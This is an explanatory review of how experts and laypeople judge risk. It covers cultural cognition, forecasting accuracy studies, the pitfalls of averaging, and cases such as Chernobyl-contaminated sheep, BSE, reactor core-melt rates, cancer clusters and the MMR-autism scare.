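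Kahan and colleagues explain the disagreement by cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit the values of one's group. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, so a mistaken view does that person little harm, but disagreeing with the group can damage their friendships and career even when they are right. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose colleagues might shun anyone anxious about global warming, and an English professor in Boston who would risk similar treatment for calling it a hoax. If they are right, people who reason well would be better at finding arguments for their group's position and explaining away arguments against it.

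The survey strongly supports the claim that worldview matters, since the two groups differed by more than four points out of ten. Its evidence that ability widens the gap is much weaker, because a correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern. The survey also measured people only once, so it could not show that learning more science would push anyone towards an extreme.

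Kahan and others tested the idea more directly in a 2017 experiment. They gave people a table of numbers and asked what it showed. A table might show that 25 people who used a skin cream got better and 7 got worse, while 32 people who did not use it got better and 18 got worse. More people improved without the cream, but the proportion who improved was higher with it, at 78% against 64%. Other participants saw tables about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. They were more often right when the correct answer suited their politics, and this bias was larger among participants who were better with numbers.

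Later studies have supported only part of this result. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that several have confirmed that people do worse on politically charged versions of the problem, including one by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues about immigration policy in Western Europe. In one replication, participants were right 69% of the time when the answer suited their beliefs and 51% when it did not. At least two studies did not find a larger bias among numerate people, but another gives it some support. These studies repeated the experiment, not the 2012 survey, so they weaken the proposed explanation for the widening gap but don't show that the gap itself was a fluke.

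Gustafsson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias, using a problem about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Telling people how to do the calculation helped only slightly, but giving them the percentages reduced the bias substantially. Some of the bias therefore seems to come from people relying on their beliefs when the evidence is hard to interpret.

Cultural cognition is a reason to doubt laypeople's judgments on both sides of a dispute. It mainly explains why laypeople disagree with one another, and it explains a gap between laypeople and experts only when the experts' view happens to suit one side. Neither side is consistently closer to the experts. Egalitarian communitarians are closer to most scientists on climate change, but hierarchical individualists are probably closer on nuclear power, which most scientists in the 2015 survey wanted to expand.

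### Bias among experts

Experts also make mistakes. According to a list by Fischhoff and others, which Bostrom repeats, experts sometimes rely too much on limited data, see order in random events, fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe, and place too much confidence in their analyses. They also overlook factors such as human error and common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood that stops both pumps, the chance of losing both is about 100 times greater. A resident who distrusts the one-in-a-million figure would then be closer to the truth than an expert who left out the flood.

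Experts' judgments also vary with where they work. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic reported in 1992 that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. In 1993 Barke and Jenkins-Smith found a similar division over nuclear power and radioactive waste. According to Bostrom, university scientists tended to see greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, and life scientists saw greater risks than scientists in other fields.

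Toxicologists' views may differ by employer because employers influence their staff, or because people's beliefs affect where they work. A company's toxicologists may depend on it for their salaries, spend their days with colleagues who think its products are safe, and hear more about false alarms than about real harm. But the difference could also exist before they are hired. For example, half of a group of 600 newly qualified toxicologists might be relaxed about chemicals and half worried. If 200 of the relaxed ones and 100 of the worried ones took jobs in industry, two thirds of those in industry would be relaxed, compared with one third of those elsewhere. A survey would find a large difference between employers even though nobody had changed their mind.

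The same sorting can happen when people choose a field. Someone who thinks nuclear power is reckless is unlikely to train as a reactor engineer, so engineers as a group may have been less worried than the public before they began training. But some people study a hazard because it alarms them, and staff at AI companies may include both kinds.

A survey taken at one time can't show whether employers shape their staff's views or attract people who already hold them. To find out, researchers would need to ask people for their views before they enter a field or change jobs, and again some years later. The answer matters for judging individual experts, because someone who joined a company after concluding that its products were safe may have reached that conclusion on good evidence. It matters less when a government appoints an advisory panel, because either way a panel drawn mostly from industry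 is likely to estimate a lower risk than one drawn mostly from universities.

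## Who is more accurate when the outcome can be checked?

If a survey finds that toxicologists in industry see less danger in chemicals than toxicologists in universities do, only outcomes can show which group is right. A few studies have asked experts and laypeople the same questions and compared both groups' answers with what happened. The results vary by subject. Life insurance underwriters were slightly better than students at judging causes of death, and scientists were clearly better than the public at forecasting COVID-19, but social scientists were mostly no better than the public at predicting social change.

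### Underwriters and helicopter pilots

An underwriter decides whether to insure someone's life and at what price, which should require a good sense of what kills people. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) compared underwriters with university students in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*. They avoided two weaknesses of the study of 30 hazards by using experts who all did the same kind of work and by asking for estimates of how often people die instead of ratings of "risk".

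Participants judged how likely a person was to die from each condition, and how likely someone who already had it was to die from it. A rare disease that nearly always kills has a low death rate in the whole population but a high one among patients. The chief underwriter told the researchers that estimating the death rate among people with a condition was the essence of the job. Participants also compared conditions in pairs. Wright and colleagues later described the results in detail.

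| Task | Underwriters compared with students | Error that both groups made |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of dying from a condition | No better | Estimates too high for nearly all conditions |
| Estimate the chance of dying for someone who has it | No better | Estimates often too high |
| Pick the deadlier of two conditions | Slightly better, but chance could explain it | Few large errors in the order |
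| Say how many times deadlier it is | Significantly better | Differences too small |

The underwriters had no advantage in the direct estimates that most resembled their work. They were only slightly better at judging ratios, though that skill may be enough for the job, since someone who knows that one condition is five times as deadly as another can rank applicants sensibly without knowing either death rate.

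Pilots get more information about their mistakes than underwriters do. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared how 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots and 28 trainees rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees had flown an average of 55 hours, against 2,412 for the experienced pilots, so they were novices rather than laypeople. All the participants were men who had attended the same military academy, so sex and education can't explain any difference between the groups.

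On average, the experienced pilots' ratings correlated only weakly (0.29) with how often the incidents had happened, and the trainees' ratings hardly correlated at all (−0.04). The pilots may have known more than 0.29 implies, because they rated an incident as riskier if they thought it was likely to kill someone, which is a reasonable way to judge riskiness.

The accident records contained no lightning strikes, birdstrikes or electrical failures, but the trainees rated these 16 to 20 points riskier than the pilots did. Thomson and colleagues suggest this was because instructors had discussed rare and common incidents about equally. More experienced participants knew better which incidents were common, but they were also more willing to take risks. When participants chose between a safe and a risky action in five imaginary situations, such as a request to pick up casualties while returning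 to base with a failed generator, those with more flying hours chose the risky action more often. Thomson and colleagues thought overconfidence might explain this.

### The first months of COVID-19

In April 2020, 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople forecast how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared their forecasts with the outcomes. The researchers gave the laypeople a numeracy test and analysed the top-scoring quarter separately, partly because some of the others had found the instructions hard to follow. The table shows each group's median forecast.

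| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

All three groups expected far too few deaths. The experts' median was the closest, but the actual number was still two and a half times as high.

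The forecasts of deaths make the public look better informed than it was, because two errors partly cancel out. Laypeople greatly underestimated how many people the virus would infect and greatly overestimated the share of those people it would kill. The experts were roughly right about the British death rate and much closer than laypeople on infections. Numerate laypeople were between the experts and the public as a whole on every question, so skill with numbers helped but did not replace knowledge of the subject.

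Deaths were the only outcome counted directly. Recchia and colleagues took the other outcomes from death rates that a team at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020, so on those questions they scored experts partly against later experts' estimates. On deaths, the experts had a modest advantage over numerate laypeople. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the typical numerate layperson by a factor of 3.3. Chance could explain that difference, although the experts did significantly better when the researchers measured error in numbers of deaths.

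Three quarters of the experts were men, compared with about half of the laypeople. Rowe and Wright had objected to earlier studies because of differences like this. When Recchia and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the experts were still more accurate on all four questions. However, the experts were a broad group recruited through social media, which included 65 statisticians and 44 mathematical modellers but only 19 epidemiologists. The experts probably answered quickly, without running a model, so the results may not apply to scientists who advise governments.

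For each forecast, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. If they were well calibrated, their ranges would contain the truth on an average of three of the four questions. The experts averaged 1.8, the most numerate laypeople 0.7 and all laypeople 0.5. On the question about deaths, 36% of the experts, 16% of the most numerate laypeople and 10% of all laypeople gave a range that contained the truth. The experts knew more and were more aware of what they didn't know, but they were still much too confident.

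Experts are overconfident in many fields. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges from 27 studies, mostly of experienced professionals judging problems in their own field. Participants were 90% sure that each range contained the true value, but in all 27 studies it did so less than 90% of the time. Experts also sometimes overestimate a danger. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, published forecasts tended to be too high, and only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. In both epidemics, forecasters considered too narrow a range of outcomes plausible.

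People without medical training who practise forecasting may do as well as specialists. In early May 2020, a panel of disease experts gave a median forecast of 256,000 American COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year, and users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave 197,000. The experts were closer to the eventual 379,705, and both groups' 80% ranges included it. But on several other COVID-19 questions, a group of Metaculus forecasters appears to have beaten experts who model infectious disease. Recchia and colleagues therefore don't conclude that specialists untrained in forecasting would beat laypeople who practise it.

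### Social change and politics

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments held during the pandemic. They covered 12 measures of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams of social scientists received more than three years of monthly data and forecast the next 12 months, starting in May 2020. The organisers gave the same data to 802 members of the public.

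They also compared the teams with three simple statistical rules. One predicted the historical average, another extended a straight-line trend, and the third was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those in the past.

Averaged over all 12 measures, the scientists and the public were about equally accurate. The scientists did better than the public on four: life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of how people associate gender with careers. They beat all three statistical rules on only one measure.

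That last comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could have known in advance which rule would work best for which measure. The scientists did significantly better than the average performance of the three rules on three measures, though they tended to do worse overall. They improved in a second tournament six months later, when 120 teams had newer data and the earlier entrants had learned how their forecasts were doing. This time they beat all three rules on five measures and the rules' average performance on seven, though a straight line predicted polarisation much better than they did. Feedback may have helped, but the new data also covered the first months of the pandemic, which would have made forecasting easier. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so much of the early success was probably luck.

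Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, tested quicker judgments of the kind scientists give to journalists. In spring 2020 they asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, whether things such as depression, loneliness and violent crime would rise or fall in the United States. Six months later the scientists were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as someone tossing a coin would be, and a sample of 394 Americans did no better or worse. For the five outcomes the researchers could check after a year, the scientists were right only 35.1% of the time.

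Unforeseeable events in 2020 don't seem to fully explain the scientists' inaccurate predictions. In the autumn, the researchers asked another group of scientists how the same things had changed over the previous six months. These scientists were right 51.9% of the time. Most of them had seen little data on what had happened, so they had little chance to correct their theories from experience.

In the tournaments, teams forecast more accurately if they had published on the topic, used simple models and relied on past data. Knowing the subject did not help in the survey, where people apparently answered mostly by intuition. Expertise may improve forecasts of society only when experts check their ideas against data. The public doesn't seem to expect this limitation, since Hutcherson and colleagues found that Americans thought psychologists would predict social change more accurately than politicians,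 ordinary people and most other kinds of scientist would.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had reached a similar conclusion about politics in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), after collecting political experts' forecasts for about two decades. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than both. According to the Forecasting Collaborative, experts often do no better than chance at predicting specific political events. Recchia and colleagues report that Tetlock and others also found that the experts who advised policymakers and gave interviews most often tended to be more overconfident. This may be because journalists prefer experts who sound certain, or because confident experts seek attention.

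Even in politics, people can make careful probability judgments. Tetlock's later team, the Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, was extremely well calibrated in a tournament run by an American intelligence agency. The team credited training, teamwork and incentives for accuracy. Another study examined more than 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports and found them underconfident, meaning that the analysts could have used probabilities closer to 0% and 100%. The researchers thought this might be because analysts have to answer for their mistakes. These studies used different questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accountability.

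### What experts need in order to learn

Weather forecasting is the best case for expert judgment. In 1985, Murphy and Brown found that forecasters at the US National Weather Service gave more accurate probabilities for some kinds of weather than the available statistical methods, whose results the forecasters had in front of them. Wright and colleagues note that the forecasters have plentiful data, quick feedback and practice at putting numbers on their uncertainty, and that people who use the forecasts often suggest improvements.

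A review by two of the same researchers found good expert judgment in six studies and poor judgment in nine. They suggested that experts are likely to judge poorly unless they have both a familiar task and adequate data and feedback. This would explain why experts on bridge and interest rates have been well calibrated while clinical psychologists have not. The underwriters had a familiar task but little feedback.

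Feedback can also mislead. Wright and colleagues repeat the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. They leave small tips, and the waiter concludes that the guess was right. A successful warning can instead make a good forecast look wrong. If a forecast of a severe epidemic persuades people to stay at home, fewer of them die, and the forecaster may look like an alarmist. Weather forecasters avoid both problems because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

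For accidents, frequent feedback is neither possible nor desirable. Thomson and colleagues argue that experts can learn from a few events if someone investigates them thoroughly and the risk stays the same for a long time. After a helicopter accident in Turkey, a committee interviews the surviving pilots, estimates how much each cause contributed and sends a report to every unit. The chance that a hydraulic system fails changes little from year to year, so old reports remain useful. Such reports would be less useful for a technology that changes quickly, because they might describe designs no longer in use. There are no past cases to investigate for an event like human extinction, which experts and superforecasters were asked about in the 2022 tournament.

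A model can forecast better than experts when the outcome follows a stable pattern. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three studies that compared human forecasts of epidemics with those of models. People tended to be better at predicting the number of cases. In the two studies of COVID-19, however, the combined human forecast of deaths was worse than the combined model forecast, and including only self-described experts made no difference. Deaths follow cases fairly regularly after a few weeks, and a model can use that pattern. Cases depend more on how people and governments react, which human forecasters may have been better at anticipating.

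All these studies covered hazards or trends that researchers had already identified, so they can't show who is better at noticing a new danger. Laypeople have sometimes noticed one before experts did.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Combining many people's forecasts is one of the simplest ways to improve them. Each forecast contains errors particular to that person, and if some are too high and others too low, they partly cancel out. Errors that everyone makes do not. If the personal errors are independent and average zero,

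expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (typical personal error)² / *n*

where *n* is the number of people. Suppose everyone in a group shares a mistaken assumption that makes their forecasts 10 points too low, and each person also has a typical error of 20 points. One person's forecast has an expected squared error of 10² + 20² = 500, equivalent to being wrong by about 22 points. Averaging 25 people reduces the squared error to 100 + 16 = 116, or about 11 points. Ten thousand people would still be wrong by about 10.

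In a 2023 experiment at the University of Auckland, averaging made a less expert group's forecasts much more accurate, but not as accurate as a typical researcher's. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* reports that people recruited at the university forecast the results of a behavioural study, first without help from a chatbot. The median participant's unaided forecasts had an average squared error of 0.28. Combining the forecasts of one group of about 116 people reduced the error to 0.13, while the median forecaster in a separate group of researchers scored 0.09 alone.

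The COVID-19 survey had a much larger crowd of more than 1,700 laypeople, but their median forecast of 20,000 deaths was still further from the truth than the median forecast of about 100 experts. Most people in both groups expected too few deaths, so taking the median could not correct the error.

Majority votes can make a shared mistake worse. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. In the survey by Hutcherson and colleagues, only 9% of scientists correctly predicted the direction in which depression would change over a year, and 21% did so for loneliness. A majority vote of those scientists would have been wrong on both questions, even though a randomly chosen scientist had some chance of being right.

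Disease modellers had the same problem at the start of the pandemic. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed them repeatedly and combined their forecasts with equal weight. In the survey of 16 and 17 March 2020, 18 modellers predicted how many US cases officials would have reported by 29 March. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, but the count reached 139,061, higher than the largest number that 15 of the 18 had thought plausible. Adding more modellers with the same assumptions would have made the average steadier without making it more accurate.

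## When have laypeople been right and experts wrong?

When experts share a mistaken assumption, people outside their field may notice the mistake or refuse to rely on the assumption. British officials misjudged how long sheep would stay radioactive after the Chernobyl accident, and they misjudged whether people could catch a fatal brain disease from beef. Nuclear engineers expected reactor cores to melt much less often than they have. In all three cases, many laypeople distrusted the official view, and events partly supported them.

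### Radioactive sheep in Cumbria

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and in early May thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto British hills. Government scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb from Cumbria, in northern England, with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and similar restrictions soon followed in Scotland. Across the UK, the restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

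The three weeks came from what scientists knew about lambs, which excrete caesium fast enough for the concentration in their bodies to halve every 12 days. Starting from 1,500, it should fall in 21 days to

1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 446 becquerels per kilogram,

which is well under the limit. But this works only if the lambs stop eating caesium. The scientists assumed that the soil would bind it and keep it out of new grass, as happens in the lowland clay soils where they had studied it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Plants took it up through their roots, and the lambs ate it again. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite, and the last restrictions ended only in June 2012.

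Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which drew on long interviews with the farmers, found that they were right mostly about sheep and hills. They did not predict the soil chemistry. Scientists told them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures. The farmers knew that valley grass was scarce, and one said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also tried spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, and fenced sheep into small plots to measure the effect. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition in a pen and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

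The farmers' suspicions about the source of the caesium are harder to judge. Many blamed Sellafield, a nuclear complex close to the worst-affected farms. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957 and spread caesium over much the same area, and the authorities had kept many details of the fire secret. For at least a year, government scientists insisted that the caesium on the hills came from Chernobyl, citing its ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. That ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout but about ten to one in older material from Sellafield, because caesium-134 decays faster. The scientists had been wrong to rule Sellafield out, as was any farmer who blamed it for everything. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

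Some farmers also thought the government had known about the contamination for years and was waiting for something else to blame. Wynne doesn't establish this, but he reports that some ecologists later said they had known the caesium would persist and had told the government so. If they had, the ministry had been given the relevant expert knowledge but was listening to experts in the wrong subject.

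Officials may have been more accurate about the danger to consumers than about how long the caesium would last. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 led to an estimate that people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted areas would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, below a reference level of 1 millisievert. The surveys took place about 25 years after the accident, so the estimate can't show how safe unrestricted lamb would have been in 1986.

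It is also debatable whether the farmers were laypeople. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, re-examined the case by asking what kinds of expertise each side had. The farmers were experts on hill sheep, where they had their clearest successes, though they were laypeople on caesium.

### BSE in British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Vets in Britain identified it in November 1986, and it spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In 1988 the government asked a small group of scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger. They reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. In the following years, the warning got less attention than the reassurance.

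Their conclusion relied on an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease in sheep. People had eaten sheep for more than 200 years, apparently without catching it. If BSE was scrapie that had passed to cattle through their feed, it would probably be harmless to people too. But nobody had shown that BSE would behave like scrapie, and experiments on such slow diseases take years.

In May 1990 scientists reported a similar disease in a pet cat, an animal not known to catch scrapie. Some local authorities took beef off school menus, and many shoppers stopped buying it. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

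The government announced on 20 March 1996 that BSE had probably passed to humans. Nisbet reports that 178 people died of the human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Many of the early victims were young.

The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), from an official investigation led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied. The government had believed that the risk to people was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. It took sensible precautions, but it did not tell the public, or even the people enforcing those precautions, that BSE might endanger humans. Because the enforcers believed BSE was not a danger to people, they were less rigorous. The government's reassurance was therefore inaccurate and probably also increased the risk.

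Shoppers in 1990 did not know beef the way the farmers knew sheep. But they had heard a report about a cat, the government plainly wanted them to keep eating beef, and they could buy other meat. Avoiding beef was therefore reasonable, though they could not tell from this how many people would die. The best-known critic of the official view, the microbiologist Richard Lacey, warned that Britain could virtually lose a generation. Specialists also had trouble estimating the number, and Ghani and colleagues (2000), in *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain*, still could not rule out 136,000 cases.

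The 178 deaths are about one for every 300,000 people in Britain. Officials were wrong about whether BSE could kill people, but the most alarmed critics overestimated the number of deaths by orders of magnitude. Comparing their predictions with the actual number is a little unfair, since banning the most infectious cattle organs from food probably saved lives.

### How often reactor cores melt

The worst reactor accidents begin when the fuel in the core overheats and melts. Engineers had little experience of this when they first estimated how often it would happen. An official American study in 1957 described an accident that could kill 3,400 people, and experts polled for the study put the odds at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody would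 ever know the exact figure.

Later estimates came from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and multiply the estimates. In an early version from 1966, quoted in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014), General Electric supposed that a catastrophe required three systems to fail and that each failed once in 100 years. That gives (1/100)³, or one in a million.

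The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and called the risk to the public comparatively small. American reactors of the kind it covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but that record was too short to test the estimate well. The chance of seeing no melts in that time was 99% if the estimate was right, and still 90% if the true risk was ten times higher.

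By the end of 2012 commercial reactors around the world had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate,

expected core melts = 15,247 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.76

Raju counts eight reactors whose fuel melted significantly: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown for every 1,906 reactor-years, about ten times the predicted rate. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total is six, or one for every 2,541 reactor-years.

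Other counts of nuclear accidents differ because there is no agreed list. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear risk, uses 11 meltdowns, while Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers includes only Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Windscale fire.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per melt | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | 15 |
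| Raju, by reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 | 10 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 | 8 |
| IMechE | 3 | 14,000 | 4,600 | 4 |

Every count is higher than the prediction, but the 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors of the types then in use. Saint-Laurent and Chernobyl had different designs, which leaves three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Greifswald and Fukushima. Even if all 15,247 reactor-years had come from the types studied, the chance of three or more accidents at the predicted rate would be only about 4%. American commercial reactors of this kind had run for nearly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012, with one core melt. For that many reactor-years, the predicted rate gives 0.2 melts on average and a nearly one in five chance of at least one. The world record makes the estimate look several times too low, but the American record alone doesn't refute it.

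The study also described its probabilities for nuclear accidents as uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. If that margin applied to core melts, the upper limit would be 1 in 4,000. At that rate, 3.8 accidents would be expected worldwide, and six would not be very surprising. But a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself found that the people who wrote the study's summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the uncertainty justified. Raju notes that in 1978, after an outside review, the commission said it no longer regarded the study's numerical estimates of overall risk as reliable. The industry did not entirely agree. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, described research that compared the study's predictions with the records of commercial and US Navy reactors and concluded that its error margins were not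 necessarily "greatly understated".

The main difficulty is that failures are not independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly 12 would fail is about 1 in 85 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Engineers knew in 1975 that a single cause could make several parts fail, but they had not found all such causes. In a later report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed leaking pump seals and dependencies between systems among the problems less well recognised in the earlier study, and advised caution about any estimate below 1 in 100,000.

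Manufacturers have nonetheless published much lower figures for newer designs. Westinghouse put the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident in the country at "1-in-infinity". Raju calculates that past accidents rule out such low rates even if safety has improved exponentially. Those accidents happened in older designs, however, so their relevance to a new design depends on how much it shares with them. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* also finds about one melt per 1,900 reactor-years, but it describes today's risk as significantly lower because most of the melts came early and many were at research reactors.

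In the 1970s, some people doubted that engineers could foresee every way a reactor might fail. They had a good point, even if they didn't know which failures were missing from the calculation.

### How many people reactor accidents kill

Laypeople did worse at estimating deaths. In the study of 30 hazards, many expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and some expected at least 100,000.

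The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Three Mile Island Accident* that part of the core melted in 1979 and nobody was hurt. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months. Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated that it would eventually cause about 16,000 deaths from cancer, in *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident*. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, while the stress and disruption of the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000.

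Those who answered "more than 10,000" may not have been so far wrong. The Reactor Safety Study's worst case of 3,300 deaths left out later cancer deaths, which the study elsewhere estimated at up to 1,500 a year for about 30 years, or 45,000 in all. Someone who imagined the worst possible accident and included later cancer deaths could therefore reasonably give a five-figure answer.

An answer of 100,000 deaths is much harder to defend, and even tens of thousands would be far from typical for a core melt. The study's estimate for the most likely kind of core melt was fewer than one death in the short term. That estimate has been much more accurate than its estimate of how often cores would melt.

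A forecaster who underestimates the frequency of accidents tenfold but is right about the deaths in each one will underestimate the overall risk tenfold, while someone who is right about frequency but puts the deaths 30 times too high will overestimate the risk by a factor of 30. So being right to distrust the engineers' estimate of frequency didn't make a person's view of the whole risk more accurate than theirs.

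### How often alarms are right

It is easy to find three cases in which officials were too confident, because inquiries and sociologists study the cases that went wrong. Hardly anyone investigates a product that officials called safe and that turned out to be safe. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* says that researchers now favour cases where local knowledge proved better than expert accounts. According to *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, Wynne's study seems to be the model for such work. A fair assessment needs a larger set of alarms, including false ones.

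Two reviews of alarms about health and the environment appear to contradict each other. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four really were false. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Goodman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, reviewed 428 investigations of places where people suspected an unusual number of cancers. Investigators confirmed an increase for 72 of the 567 types of cancer they examined (13%), linked three of the increases to a suspected exposure, and found a clear cause for one.

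About 5% of the alarms in the first review were false, and about 0.2% of those in the second led to the discovery of a clear cause. The difference comes largely from how each set of cases began.

Hansen and Tickner started from cases that other writers had cited as examples of needless regulation. An alarm usually became a well-known example only if it had enough evidence behind it to persuade scientists or regulators to take it seriously, so the list left out thousands of weaker alarms. They also counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence showed that there was no danger. Some of the other 84 concerned real hazards, but others were still unresolved or had never led to regulation, so the result doesn't mean that all 84 warnings were correct. The warnings also didn't all come from laypeople, since government health officials had raised the alarm about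 swine flu.

Goodman and colleagues started much nearer the beginning of the process, in which residents, doctors or local officials notice several cancers on a few streets and ask for an explanation, and a state or federal agency investigates. Chance produces many such clusters. If nothing unusual is happening in 10,000 neighbourhoods, about 100 will still have a cancer rate so high that chance would produce it only 1% of the time. People living in one of those 100 notice the cancers around them but don't see the rates in the other neighbourhoods.

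The second result also makes laypeople look worse than it should. Many cancer clusters have too few cases to identify a cause statistically, and by the time a cancer appears, the exposure may have ended decades earlier. The clusters with "no clear cause" therefore include both coincidences and real hazards that investigators could not prove.

Neither figure measures the chance that a new lay warning is right. The cancer clusters are more like ordinary lay alarms, and they suggest that most suspicions based on a handful of local cases will not be confirmed. The alleged false alarms suggest that once a warning has enough support to start a serious debate about regulation, dismissing it as a scare is often premature.

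### Vaccines and autism

Laypeople who feared that vaccines cause autism were wrong, and the fear did a lot of damage, although a doctor helped to start it. *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia* (Wakefield and colleagues, 1998) described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight associated the onset of symptoms with the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The paper did not prove a connection, but at a press conference Andrew Wakefield suggested giving the three vaccines separately. Journalists later found that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield. The *Lancet*, which had published the paper, retracted it in 2010.

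British health officials were right when they said the MMR vaccine was safe, but parents had a recent reason to distrust them. Two years earlier, the government had admitted that it was probably wrong to say beef was safe, and the BSE Inquiry concluded that the disease had damaged public confidence in official statements about risk.

The share of English children who had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. In 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles since 1992.

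Many parents had really seen their child change soon after the injection. British children usually get their first dose at about the age when signs of autism become noticeable, so the two often occur close together by coincidence. Suppose 600,000 children are born in a year, 1% of them are autistic, and 90% of those autistic children get the vaccine, which makes 5,400 children. If their parents are equally likely to first notice the signs in any of the 12 months after the injection, about 450 families will notice them within the first month, even though the vaccine had no effect.

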